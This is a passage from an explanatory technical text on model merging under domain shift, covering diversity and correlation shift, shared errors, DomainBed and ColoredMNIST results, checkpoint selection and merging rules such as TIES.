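Merging helps in a new domain when unfamiliar inputs make the source models disagree, because averaging cancels part of the disagreement. It helps little when all the source models rely on a pattern that no longer holds in the new domain, because they then make the same errors. A single change of domain can cause both disagreement and shared errors.

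### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Suppose a developer trains a wildlife classifier on daytime photographs and then also uses it at night. The night photographs look different from the training photographs, but the correct label for a lynx is still "lynx". This is a diversity shift, in which new kinds of input appear but the rule linking input to label stays the same.

In a correlation shift, the inputs may look familiar, but a feature that used to correlate with the label no longer does. The standard example is ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, where the task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). The colour matches the label on 90% of the images in one domain, 80% in another and only 10% in the third, so a model that relies on colour is usually wrong in the third domain.

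Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, named the two shifts and defined a measure for each. They look at features that don't determine the label, such as lighting or colour. If p describes the training data and q the new domain, the measures are

diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz.

Here z is a value of such a feature and y is a label. S contains the values that occur in only one of the two domains, and T contains those that occur in both. Each measure lies between 0 and 1.

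If 40% of the new wildlife photographs show night scenes and the training data has none, the diversity shift is ½ × 0.4 = 0.2. For ColoredMNIST, suppose a model is trained on equal parts of the first two domains, where colour matches the label 85% of the time on average, and tested on the third, where it matches 10% of the time. For each colour, the probability of each label changes by 0.75, which adds up to 1.5 over the two labels. If half the digits are red in both the training and test data, the correlation shift is ½ × (0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.5) = 0.75, and the diversity shift is zero.

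*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as a generalization of the older concept of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the probability of each label given the input does not.

Ye and colleagues estimated the two shifts in real pictures by training a network to tell the domains apart and applying the formulas to its learned features. Most datasets had mainly one kind of shift. Diversity shift dominated in TerraIncognita (photographs from wildlife cameras) and Camelyon17 (medical images), and correlation shift dominated in ColoredMNIST. ImageNet-V2 looks almost the same as ImageNet, yet they found a noticeable correlation shift between the two. Their estimate of correlation shift needs labels from the new domain, so a developer with only unlabelled pictures can't use it to predict whether merging will help.

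### How the shifts affect bias and variance

In the error formula from Ramé and colleagues, averaging reduces the variance between training runs but does not change the bias, which is the error of the average run. They also worked out how each kind of domain shift affects these two terms.

If the bias is small on data from the training domain, predictions averaged over training runs closely match the rule that linked inputs to labels in training. If that rule is different in the new domain, the averaged predictions are wrong by roughly the difference between the old rule and the new one. The square of this difference, averaged over the new inputs, is the part of the bias that comes from correlation shift.

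A model that judges ColoredMNIST digits by colour alone gives "high" a probability of 0.85 for a colour that goes with "high" in training, but in the third domain the right value is 0.10. The bias is −0.75 and its square is about 0.56. The squared bias doesn't depend on the number of models, so merging a hundred such models would leave it unchanged.

A second part of the bias comes from inputs outside the training range. The training data doesn't determine the average run's output there, and any gap between that output and the right answer adds to the bias. The bees on the hummingbird feeder are an example, because in training feeders appeared only in the "hummingbird" class. Under Ye and colleagues' definition, the same case is a correlation shift, because feeders occur in both domains and only their link to the label changes. The two papers therefore classify the case differently, but averaging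 leaves the error unchanged under either definition.

The argument about variance uses very wide networks, whose behaviour is simple enough to calculate. A function K(x, x′), called a kernel, measures how similar two inputs are to such a network. If the training inputs hardly resemble each other, the variance between runs on a new input x is approximately

var(x) ≈ K(x, x) − (1/λ) Σ K(x, xᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over the training inputs xᵢ and λ is the similarity of each training input to itself. Suppose λ and K(x, x) are both 1. An input with similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two training images, and none to the others, has a variance of 1 − 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.39. With similarities of 0.2 and 0.1, the variance is 0.95. The less an input resembles the training data, the less that data constrains the runs, and the more their answers scatter.

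Ramé and colleagues average this expression over the new domain. This average grows with the distance between the training inputs and the new ones, so diversity shift raises variance. Merging reduces this variance, except for the part the runs share.

Both results concern squared error, and averaging can lower squared error while giving fewer right answers, as an earlier example showed. The results also rest on strong assumptions. The bias result assumes a network and a training set large enough to make the bias small on familiar data. The variance result assumes very wide networks and training images that hardly resemble each other, and the assumption about images doesn't describe a collection with hundreds of pictures of deer well.

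The conclusion that merging handles diversity shift is also incomplete. New kinds of input raise the variance, which merging reduces, but they can raise the second part of the bias too, which merging does not reduce. Ramé and colleagues suggest that broad pre-training can help, because a picture that looks new may still share features with familiar ones.

### Results on DomainBed and ColoredMNIST

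The five collections on which Ramé and colleagues tested their merges of 20 networks come from DomainBed, a standard set of tests for new domains. Diversity shift dominates in all five. For each test, they held out one domain and trained the networks on the others combined. The single model in this table is the run with the highest accuracy on held-back images from the training domains, and all figures are accuracies in percent:

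| Collection | Single model | Output ensemble of 20 | Merge of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PACS (photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 85.9 | 88.1 | 88.7 |
| VLCS (four collections of photographs) | 78.1 | 78.5 | 78.4 |
| OfficeHome (household objects in four styles) | 69.4 | 71.7 | 72.1 |
| TerraIncognita (four wildlife camera locations) | 50.4 | 50.8 | 51.4 |
| DomainNet (345 classes in six styles) | 44.3 | 47.0 | 47.4 |
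| ColoredMNIST, reversed domain | 10.3 | 9.9 | 10.6 |

Merging gained 2.0 points on average across the first five collections, but the gains were uneven. In PACS, the merge was 4.6 points better than the single model on sketches but only 0.9 points better on photographs, where the single model was already 97.4% accurate. In TerraIncognita, merging gained 5.3 points at one camera location and lost 3.6 at another, although the single model's accuracy at the second location varied a lot between repetitions.

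Merging can bring only a small gain even when the domain is very unfamiliar. On DomainNet's quick drawings, it raised accuracy from 13.5% to 16.1%, so the merged model was still wrong on about five drawings in six. This is consistent with the theory if the average run is also wrong on most of these drawings.

Ramé and colleagues also checked how shared errors relate to the gain from merging. They merged sets of two to nine networks and tested the merged models on the artistic pictures in OfficeHome. For each pair of networks in a set, they compared the number of errors that differed with the number that both networks made on the same pictures. The more the errors differed, the more the merged model improved on its sources.

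ColoredMNIST is the opposite case. A quarter of its labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that uses only shape can match at most about 75% of them. When the third domain is held out, colour matches 85% of the training labels, so it predicts them better than shape does. The networks learn to rely on colour, and all of them score about 10% on the held-out domain, where the link between colour and label is reversed.

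Two models that are each right on 10.3% of the images must both be wrong on at least 79.4% of them. With only two possible labels, they give the same wrong answer on all of these. Their selection ceiling is therefore at most 20.6%, and averaging their outputs cannot raise accuracy above it.

The networks can learn shape. When Ramé and colleagues held out the first domain instead, the training data combined a domain where colour matched 80% of the labels with one where it matched 10%, so colour was almost useless. The single model scored 71.5%. Merging 20 models lowered this to 69.1%, while the output ensemble scored 71.0%. Most of the loss therefore came from averaging the parameters.

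Ramé and colleagues conclude that ColoredMNIST needs training methods that look for invariant features, which predict the label in every domain. Two such methods, IRM and Fishr, reached 58.5% and 58.9% accuracy on the reversed domain, but only when the model was chosen using labelled images from that domain. Without those labels, they scored 10.2% and 10.1%, no better than ordinary training. The merge of 20 models scored 10.6% with or without the labels.

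### Why merging can still repair joint errors on ImageNet variants

Merging can repair some errors caused by misleading features, despite the results on ColoredMNIST. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) reports that, on ImageNet variants, merging a zero-shot model with its fine-tuned version produces a model that correctly classifies some photographs that both get wrong. The paper attributes these repairs to the variety of misleading features that the models use, and tests this explanation on two other coloured versions of the MNIST digits.

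In MultiColorMNIST, each image has 32 coloured patches, and in training each patch's colour indicates which of the ten digits is shown. In the new domain, a patch's colour may instead be random. Individual models learned to use different subsets of the patches, so an ensemble used more of them and did better. SingleColorMNIST has only one patch, and an ensemble gave no improvement there.

The difference follows from the margins. When several patches fail at random, they tend to point to different wrong digits, so two models that rely on different patches often predict different wrong digits. Averaging can then put the right digit first. When every model relies on the same patch, a failure pushes them all towards the same wrong digit. SingleColorMNIST has nine wrong digits for each image, so the lack of improvement there isn't simply due to having too few wrong digits to choose from.

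If all 32 patches switched together to the colour of the same wrong digit, models that used different patches would still agree on that digit. Merging therefore has two requirements, neither of which ColoredMNIST meets: the models must rely on different misleading features, and those features must not point to the same wrong answer.

The claim that merging cannot handle correlation shift does not apply to every pair of models. The biases of a zero-shot model and a fine-tuned one can partly cancel. Two models fine-tuned on ImageNet are closer to the ColoredMNIST case if both have learned to rely on feeders.

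### Merging models trained in different domains

In DomainBed, every source model trained on all the available domains. Other researchers train one model per domain and merge them, for example because hospitals can't share patient data. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) merges across both domains and training steps to reduce conflicts between domains. We can learn about shared errors from such merges only if we know whether any source model was already competent in the test domain.

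*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf, 2025) tests merging on BigEarthNet, a collection of satellite images that record the same places in different bands of light. The researchers trained two copies of a small network, each on a different band or combination of bands, and tested merges of the two on images of both kinds, so each source model's training covered half of the test domain.

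Some merged models scored up to 15 points below the average of the two copies they were made from in weighted average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks the correct labels. This happened even though the loss barrier between the copies was close to zero, which normally suggests that models are safe to merge. The drop was largest when the two bands were far apart in wavelength, and smaller when the models had trained on combinations that shared a band.

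Loss can hide such a drop because it depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose a model for a two-class task gives the correct label a probability of 0.999 on 80% of images and 0.001 on the rest. Its average loss, measured as −ln of that probability, is about 1.38. A less confident model might give the correct label 0.6 on 65% of images and 0.3 on the rest. Its accuracy would be 15 points lower, but its loss would be only about 0.75. Frankle and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring their barrier in errors instead of loss.

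Each copy had trained on one of the two bands in the test, so the BigEarthNet result mainly shows that a merge can lose what one source had learned. It doesn't show what happens to errors both sources make.

Hepburn and colleagues did measure such errors in another experiment, with networks trained on halves of CIFAR-10. They compared models from the same low-loss region with models trained from different random starts. Two ResNets from the same region gave the same wrong answer on 19.7% of images and different wrong answers on 4.5%. With different starts, the figures were 10.5% and 8.1%. So when both models were wrong, they gave the same answer about 81% of the time in the first group and 56% in the second. Some of this overlap is built in, because the first group contained interpolated models, which mix the same source parameters.

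### Domain experts on an unseen domain

In *Bridging Domains through Subspace-Aware Model Merging*, Chaves, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one CLIP model per domain, merged all but one, and tested the merged model on the remaining domain, which none of its source models had trained on.

The merging method SCORE works on each layer separately. It breaks the change that fine-tuning made to the layer's weights into directions, ordered by strength. It then builds one shared set of perpendicular directions from the strongest directions of all the models, and rewrites every model's change in terms of this set. Some of the resulting numbers link one shared direction to another. SCORE removes the unusually large ones, which are a sign of conflict between domains, and adds up the rest. Without this removal, average accuracy for the smaller CLIP model fell from 65.7% to 7.6%.

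These are some of the results for that model, in percent. The last column shows a model that trained on the test domain itself:

| Collection | Zero-shot | Merged with SCORE | Trained on the test domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PACS | 94.9 | 95.7 | 99.8 |
| OfficeHome | 79.8 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| TerraIncognita | 22.7 | 46.9 | 82.2 |
| FedISIC (skin lesions) | 23.1 | 50.1 | 61.3 |
| RetinaDomains (diabetic eye disease) | 24.4 | 35.9 | 48.7 |
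| Average of all eight collections | 55.6 | 65.7 | 78.6 |

Merging improves greatly on the zero-shot model for wildlife and medical images, but that comparison doesn't show whether merging repaired shared errors. On the two medical collections, the zero-shot model was not far above chance, which is 12.5% for eight kinds of skin lesion and 20% for five grades of eye disease. (For these two, the table gives accuracy averaged over classes.) The source models had been trained on the same diagnoses with images from other devices or collections, so some may already have been accurate on the new images. Chaves and colleagues don't report each source model's accuracy on them. The merged model's score of 50.1% on skin lesions could mean that merging repaired many shared errors, or only that it preserved the accuracy of the best source model.

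An output ensemble that averaged the experts' logits reached an average accuracy of 64.6%, so about nine of the ten points gained over the zero-shot model are available without averaging any parameters. Since an output ensemble cannot repair same-answer errors, most of the gain doesn't depend on repairing them.

SCORE adds the models' changes together, so it is also not a weighted average. Plain addition of the complete task vectors averaged 42.5%, well below the zero-shot model. The margin proof covers neither method because it requires weights that add up to 1.

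### Medical images

Ambekar, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2026), in *The Mean is the Mirage*, argue that plain averaging is unreliable for models from different hospitals. They trained one model per domain, starting from the same pre-trained network, and tested merges on a domain they had left out. Their own method adjusts the weight of each source model for every batch of images and gives more weight to the more confident models. These are the accuracies for the smaller of their two networks, in percent:

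| Task | Plain average | Output ensemble | Adjusted for each batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal or atypical cell division | 89.7 | 89.2 | 89.7 |
| Organs in CT scans | 66.9 | 69.9 | 70.2 |
| Tumour or healthy tissue | 89.5 | 92.2 | 93.9 |
| Melanoma or harmless skin lesion | 85.6 | 86.9 | 87.1 |
| Grades of diabetic eye disease | 49.5 | 49.8 | 52.3 |

The plain average was never more than three points behind the ensemble, a milder failure than the paper's title suggests. Only the eye disease task uses different medical centres as its domains; the others use types of tumour, directions of CT slice, or image features such as hairs and rulers. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about moving between hospitals than about changes in medical images generally.

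Ambekar and colleagues trace the problem mainly to the last layer, which was trained from scratch for each model. For some pairs of models, the angle between the last-layer weights exceeded 80 degrees. Averaging two weight vectors of equal length at an angle ϑ multiplies their length by cos(ϑ/2), a loss of about 23% at 80 degrees.

This shrinkage can't be the whole explanation, because reducing all the logits by the same factor leaves their order, and so the answer, unchanged. Different last layers alone can't make a merge worse than an ensemble either, since the two are then equivalent. The problem arises when the earlier layers also differ, because the averaged last layer then receives features that neither original last layer was trained on.

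Each model was highly accurate in its own domain, but Ambekar and colleagues don't report its accuracy in the new one. For the tasks with two classes, the ensemble's accuracy gives a lower bound on how often at least one source model was right, because the ensemble can be right only where at least one member is. On the tumour images, this bound was 92.2% on average. The plain average scored 89.5%, so it got some pictures wrong that at least one source model got right. Its score is no evidence that it repaired errors that all the source models shared.

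## Which checkpoints should be merged?

A good pair of source models makes different errors on the inputs that matter, but has parameters similar enough to average. These requirements conflict, because models that share more of their training are safer to average and also tend to fail on the same inputs. Measuring the source models can rule out bad pairs, but developers still have to test the merged model to find out whether merging helps.

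### Closeness against diversity

Merging two models that are almost identical gains almost nothing. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) assumes that the loss is a quadratic function of the parameters, shaped like a bowl, and works out how much averaging lowers it. For two models the result is

½[ℓ(θ0) + ℓ(θ1)] − ℓ(½θ0 + ½θ1) = ⅛(θ0 − θ1)ᵀH(θ0 − θ1),

where the matrix H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The gain is zero for identical models, and halving the distance between two models cuts it to a quarter. Differences in directions where the loss is flat add nothing, so it matters where the models differ as well as how much.

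This gain is relative to the average loss of the two source models, so the merged model can still be worse than the better one. If the losses are 0.40 and 0.50 and merging gains 0.03, the merged model has a loss of 0.42. The formula fails when the models are so far apart that a barrier lies between them, because the loss along the line between them is then no longer bowl-shaped.

The 22 trial merges in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* show how little close checkpoints may offer. All of them combined checkpoints from one training run or its direct continuations. These are average accuracies on two groups of tests, in percent:

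| Model | English | German |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The single checkpoint that the team kept | 77.39 | 80.10 |
| Average of 16 checkpoints ending with that one, later ones weighted more | 77.37 | 80.27 |
| Equal average of 13 checkpoints starting with that one | 77.28 | 80.34 |

The last merge had the best average rank over four measures, but it includes checkpoints with up to 0.3 trillion tokens of extra training, which may account for some of its German gain. The merge of 16, which had no extra training, gained 0.17 points in German and lost 0.02 in English. The team concluded that merging was not a decisive source of new capability. SK Telecom, by contrast, reports that the average of its own late checkpoints beat each of them.

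Choosing models that differ more can make averaging impossible. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied copies of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training data and the random starting values of the last layer. Some had learned the shortcut of answering yes whenever the two sentences contain the same words. Such a model answers yes when asked whether "the cat scared the dog" follows from "the dog scared the cat".

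Two models that both used the shortcut, or both avoided it, generally had no large loss barrier between them. But between a model that used it and one that didn't, the loss on ordinary test sentences rose sharply. Averaging was therefore hardest for the pairs in which one model could have corrected the other's weakness. Reordering hidden units would probably not help, because an alignment method found no reordering that matched the models better.

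When Juneja and colleagues interpolated between two models that both used the same shortcut, the loss on sentences designed to expose it fell substantially, but accuracy did not consistently improve. The interpolated models probably still chose the wrong answer, but with less confidence. An output ensemble could not have corrected those errors either, because there were only two possible answers and both models favored the wrong one.

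Models that are close can still rely on different shortcuts. Zaman and colleagues' BERT models had different planted shortcuts, and merging them did not harm accuracy on ordinary reviews. Fine-tuned image classifiers also usually have no barriers between them, even when their errors differ. A chapter of *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) looks at groups of networks whose averages all have low loss. Each network was accurate, but all the networks in a group had only a small number of correct predictions in common. Networks from different groups had even fewer in common, so closeness did increase the overlap.

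Developers can choose diverse checkpoints that still share a common starting point. Song and Zheng describe Model Ratatouille, which reuses checkpoints fine-tuned on varied auxiliary tasks, and report that averaging models with this broader training gives more robust merges.

In *AlphaWiSE*, Jain, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose two checkpoints to merge for their different strengths. Their model matches sounds, pictures and text, and it learned new kinds of sound in eight phases. One checkpoint came from ordinary fine-tuning, which adapts well to new sounds, and the other from a method that limits forgetting. They gave each of 499 blocks of parameters its own α and fitted these values on a small set of examples, mostly saved from earlier phases. The merged model beat the better of its two sources on 13 of 18 measures. They did not count the errors that both sources made, so the gain may come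 entirely from inputs that one source already got right.

### A selection procedure

The evidence on shared errors suggests the following procedure, although no experiment has validated it. A slice is one part of the test data, such as pictures of lynxes taken at night.

1. Check that the candidates have the same architecture and the same pre-trained starting point.
2. Score each candidate separately on every class and domain, including the rare classes and unfamiliar domains where the merge has to do well.
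3. For every pair, count the joint errors and the same-answer errors in each slice.
4. Discard pairs whose errors overlap heavily in the slices that matter most, even if their overall accuracy is high.
5. Merge the remaining pairs with several values of α and test the merged models.
6. Keep a merge only if it improves the worst slices compared with the best single model, and confirm the improvement on new data.

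The fifth step is necessary because the counts describe the source models, and a merged model can get questions wrong that one or even both of them answered correctly. The sixth is necessary because gains in one area can hide losses in another. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) describes a merge of two language models of different sizes that averaged 0.7525, compared with 0.7044 and 0.7424 for its sources, but warns that such averages can hide losses on individual tasks. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes averaging two specialists from the same lineage as a way to balance their abilities, not to improve all of them.

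Developers who train the merged model further should test it again afterwards. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) reports that averaging the last four checkpoints improved scores on long texts, but that the advantage did not consistently persist after later training. The averages served mainly to measure progress, and training continued from the latest unmerged checkpoint.

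### What greedy selection can miss

Many developers choose source models by greedy selection, the method behind the greedy soup described earlier. Ramé and colleagues used a version of it, evaluating each merge by its accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. The method takes little compute and tests actual merges, but it can only account for failures that occur on the held-out images.

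On ColoredMNIST, for example, 19 candidates might classify digits by colour and one by shape. On held-out images from the two training domains, where colour matches 85% of the labels, the colour models score about 85% and the shape model at most about 75%. Greedy selection therefore starts with a colour model, tries the shape model last and probably rejects it. In the domain where the colours are reversed, the colour models fall to about 10%, while the shape model could still score 75%.

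Overall accuracy can also hide changes in performance on a rare class in familiar data. If lynxes make up 1% of the held-back photographs, cutting their error rate from 30% to 20% raises overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. Greedy selection would reject a model with this improvement if it also lowered accuracy on common animals by 0.2 points.

Selecting checkpoints by accuracy may also make a merged model less safe. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) merged five versions of a language model, one of which they had trained to refuse harmful requests. They suggest that greedy selection may have dropped this safety model because it judged merges by accuracy on other tasks. Their largest greedy merge refused at most 23.0% of harmful requests. But a plain average that always included the safety model refused only 25.5%, so diluting the safety model with other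 models could by itself explain most of the low refusal rate.

### A worked example

Suppose model A mislabels 30% of lynxes, and a developer is considering two partners for it. Partner B is wrong on 20% of lynxes, but its errors have a correlation of 0.6 with A's. Partner C is wrong on 35%, and its errors have no correlation with A's. The joint error formula gives these results:

| | A with B | A with C |
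| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint errors | 17.0% | 10.5% |
| Selection ceiling | 83.0% | 89.5% |
| Possible gain over the better model of the pair | 3.0 points | 19.5 points |

C is the weaker model, but merging with it could gain much more. A is right and B is wrong on only 3% of all lynxes, so merging A with B would improve little on B alone.

Merging A with C offers the larger possible gain, but the merged model could still be less accurate than A. A and C are both right on 45.5% of lynxes, and exactly one of them is right on another 44%. Suppose the merged model keeps every answer that both have right and repairs no joint errors. If it is right on half of the disagreements, its accuracy is 67.5%, below A's 70%. To match B's 80%, it has to be right on 78% of them. The developer should therefore compare the merged model with B as well as with A and C.

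Whether the merge can do this depends on the margins. It tends to succeed if the model that is right usually favors "lynx" by a clear margin and the other is only slightly wrong. It tends to fail if C is confident when it is wrong, no matter how different its errors are from A's.

Song and Zheng describe work on models with about 100 billion parameters that optimized how much each checkpoint contributed to a merge. It got good results from checkpoints that developers would otherwise have thrown away, which is one reason not to discard weak checkpoints automatically.

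### How many examples are enough?

Rare classes have few test images, so these counts can be very uncertain. If two models make 12 joint errors on 40 lynx photographs, the measured rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 45%. Narrowing it to about five percentage points on either side would take more than 300 photographs.

In the worked example, joint error rates of 17% and 10.5% correspond to about seven and four photographs out of 40. A difference of three photographs is weak evidence for choosing C over B.

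Comparing many pairs makes the problem worse. If 20 pairs all have a true joint error rate of 15%, each should make about six joint errors on 40 photographs. If their results vary independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one pair will make two or fewer. The developer would then see a rate of 5% or less and choose that pair, although it is no better than the others. Testing the pair on new photographs would usually reveal this.

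Counting the images that only one of the two models gets right helps in comparing a merge with a source model. If the merge corrects six of the source's errors on 40 images and adds two of its own, accuracy rises by ten points. But if corrections and new errors were equally likely, those eight images would still split at least this unevenly, in either direction, about 29% of the time.

Larger tests can be inconclusive too. In *PAN 2*, the released merge led two alternatives by 17.7 and 28.3 points on the Elo scale, which rates competitors by their wins and losses. The 95% intervals, −34.1 to 90.8 and −43.0 to 128.7, both include zero. The order of the three merges changed when the team kept only the 291 judgments from matching reviewers and cases.

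When a rare class has too few images, developers can collect more or combine related slices, such as all small wild cats. Combining slices makes the counts more reliable but can hide a failure on one species.

### Do models from different families make different errors?

People often look for diversity by choosing models from different developers or families, such as Llama and Qwen. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 language models from five families. They used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal values whether a claim is true.

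With one kind of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while the share of false claims that both accepted rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Lower correlation helped so little because, according to the joint error formula, correlation accounted for only about half of the joint errors. The rest came from the models' individual error rates. Two families had only one model each, so those models, which were less accurate than average, appeared only in cross-family pairs.

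Leaving these two families out makes the comparison fairer. With the first kind of probe, the part due to correlation then falls from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims, while the part expected from independent errors rises from 4.9% to 5.1%. The total still falls by about one percentage point. Gorbett and colleagues could not distinguish this improvement from chance when the paired models were similar in size.

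Individual pairs differed far more than this. Across pairs and datasets, the share of false claims that both probes accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Counting a pair's joint errors is therefore much more informative than knowing the models' families.

These results apply directly to using one model to check another. They don't show what happens in a merge, because models from different families usually have different architectures and cannot be averaged. But the joint error formula also applies to models from one family trained with different recipes.

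### Can developers predict whether a merge will work?

Two studies from 2026 looked for measurements that predict which models merge well. Both found that comparing parameters is a poor guide.

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged language models in groups of eight, each fine-tuned for a different task. Across 25 randomly chosen groups, about two thirds of the merges lost more than 30% of the specialist's score on their worst task. Only one group stayed within 10% of the specialists' scores on every task.

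The accuracy lost in merging depended much more on the task than on the merging rule. For one 7-billion-parameter model, plain averaging lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 94.5% on classifying film reviews by sentiment. On a test of what pronouns refer to, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 19.7% with plain averaging and to 16.9% with TIES.

That test has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The merged model must have systematically favored the wrong answer or often failed to give a valid one. Merging with another rule gave 0% on two other tasks, which suggests that invalid answers were part of the problem. Some of these collapses may reflect a broken answer format more than lost knowledge.

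Cao and colleagues found almost no relationship between merging losses and measures of conflict between parameters, such as how often two models had changed a parameter in opposite directions. Differences between the models' hidden representations, the internal values they compute for an input, predicted these losses much better. This is geometrically plausible because if two models represent an input at points a distance Δ apart, any single representation must be at least Δ/2 from one of them.

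In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied whether a newly learned fact survives merging. They took questions that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model got wrong and trained a separate LoRA update for each one, using Wikipedia text about the subject. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a compact set of changes to add to them. The updates corrected the model's answers to 639 of 824 questions. The researchers then merged each update with random selections of the others and counted how often the corrected answer survived.

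Corrections survived more often when the original model gave the right answer nearly as much probability as its first choice, and the gap between these two probabilities was the best predictor of survival. The size of the weight changes had a correlation of only about 0.1 with survival. In a second experiment with 81 language tasks, merging similarly did less damage on tasks where the original model was already fairly accurate.

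This is discouraging for rare classes, which a pre-trained model may recognize least well. A fine-tuned model's ability to recognize lynxes is more likely to remain after merging if the pre-trained model already ranked "lynx" close behind "cat". Developers can check this before merging by measuring the pre-trained model's margins on the rare class.

Rahamim and colleagues also concluded that whether an update survives merging depends little on the other updates in the merge. This seems to conflict with Cao and colleagues' emphasis on compatibility, but Rahamim and colleagues tested only updates that had survived every earlier merge. Such updates are likely to survive any merge, while weaker ones may depend more on what they are merged with. Each update was also small and corrected a single answer, so the updates probably interfered with one another less than models for whole tasks do.

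Simple compatibility checks remain useful. *MergeSE* (2026) describes a tool that accepted one pair of code-analysis models, which shared a base model, and rejected another pair with different bases, mainly because their architectures and tokenizers did not match. Cosine similarity between the weight changes would have ranked the incompatible pair higher, at 0.102 versus 0.077 for the compatible pair.

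All these predictors estimate whether a merge will keep what its source models can already do. They can help a developer avoid a bad pair, but they don't indicate whether the merge will repair an error that both models make.

### How long should the source models train?

The best checkpoint to use alone is not necessarily the best one to merge. In *Less is More*, Horoi, Belilovsky and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP separately for eight image tasks and saved models after different numbers of training steps. For each number of steps, they merged the eight corresponding models. The table gives the merged models' average accuracy in percent, with the best number of steps in brackets. "Full" means that fine-tuning changed all the weights.

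| Merging rule | Full, best length | Full, 2,048 steps | LoRA, best length | LoRA, 2,048 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 65.9 (2,048) | 65.9 | 65.4 (128) | 60.3 |
| Task arithmetic | 72.7 (256) | 69.8 | 67.0 (128) | 61.1 |
| TIES | 75.8 (256) | 73.8 | 66.9 (128) | 50.7 |

With full fine-tuning, the individual models improved from 88.4% at 256 steps to 90.0% at 2,048, but two of the three merging rules gave worse results after the longer training. Plain averaging did not, although it scored lowest throughout. With LoRA, longer training worsened the results of all three rules.

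Horoi and colleagues trace the loss to difficult examples. They measured difficulty early in fine-tuning by how far a model's probabilities were from the correct label. Models learned the easy examples first, and for most of training the hardest tenth accounted for more than half of the remaining loss. Late training therefore consisted largely of fitting these examples, which may have unusual features or wrong labels.

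The merged model got some training examples wrong that the separate models had got right. The hardest 30% of training examples made up more than half of these errors, so a hard example was more than twice as likely to be among them as an easier one. This matters for rare classes, whose examples are often hard because the model has seen few like them.

When Horoi and colleagues removed the hardest 1% to 10% of examples from the training data, the merged models got worse, and removing more did more harm. The source models may learn something useful even from examples that the merged model forgets. Stopping each model's training when its accuracy levelled off worked better, and for LoRA it matched or beat the best single training length used for all the models.

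Kozodoi and colleagues reached a different conclusion about some merging rules. They used LoRA to fine-tune the 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameter versions of the language model Qwen 3.5 for five areas, including mathematics and code. They measured training length relative to the point where a model's held-out loss was lowest.

Plain averaging worked best with models that had trained for only 25% to 75% of the length needed to reach the lowest loss. At five times that length, it had lost 14 to 23 percentage points. TIES worked best at 1.5 to 3 times that length for the two smaller models and 3 to 5 times for the largest. Training this long gained TIES 2.5 to 8.7 points over merging at the usual stopping point.

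Their explanation is that longer training gives each model more useful knowledge but also more noise of its own. Plain averaging leaves that noise in the merged model, while TIES discards small changes and resolves conflicts before averaging. This is plausible, but they call it a hypothesis. The barriers between their models also grew with training length, so the models became less close as they became more diverse.

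The two studies agree that longer training hurts plain averaging of LoRA models, but they disagree about TIES. Differences in their setups could explain the disagreement. Kozodoi and colleagues used larger models and a LoRA setting that allows more varied changes. Horoi and colleagues found that such settings reduce the harm from long training. Kozodoi and colleagues also kept the training step size constant, which they say may have exaggerated the effects of overtraining.

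Their own safety results don't uniformly favor longer training with TIES either. For the largest model, the merge refused 53.5% of harmful requests when training stopped at the usual point and 68.5% when it ran three times as long. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the refusal rate fell from 36.0% to 16.5% over the same range.

Developers who train their own source models can save several checkpoints from each run and treat them all as candidates instead of relying on either rule. Both studies merged models for different tasks, so most of the forgotten examples were ones that only one source model had learned. But two models fine-tuned on the same photographs may both have learned to recognize the same difficult lynxes, and merging is more likely to preserve what both models have learned.

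## What can repair an error that every available checkpoint makes?

When every checkpoint makes the same error, the most dependable repair is to train on labelled examples of the failing cases. More elaborate merging rules, and coefficients chosen separately for each input, only recombine what the checkpoints already contain. Extrapolating past one of the models can go further, but only if some checkpoint shows the error more strongly than another. If no training produces a competent model, the system can decline to answer and refer the input to a person.

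### Other merging rules

A plain average gives every parameter of a source model the same weight. TIES, Fisher merging and RegMean change this to reduce conflicts between models.

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, start from the models' task vectors. TIES has three steps:

1. Keep only the largest changes in each task vector, typically the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the positive changes and the negative changes across the models, and choose the direction with the larger total.
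3. Average the changes in that direction, ignore the others, and add the result to the pre-trained parameter.

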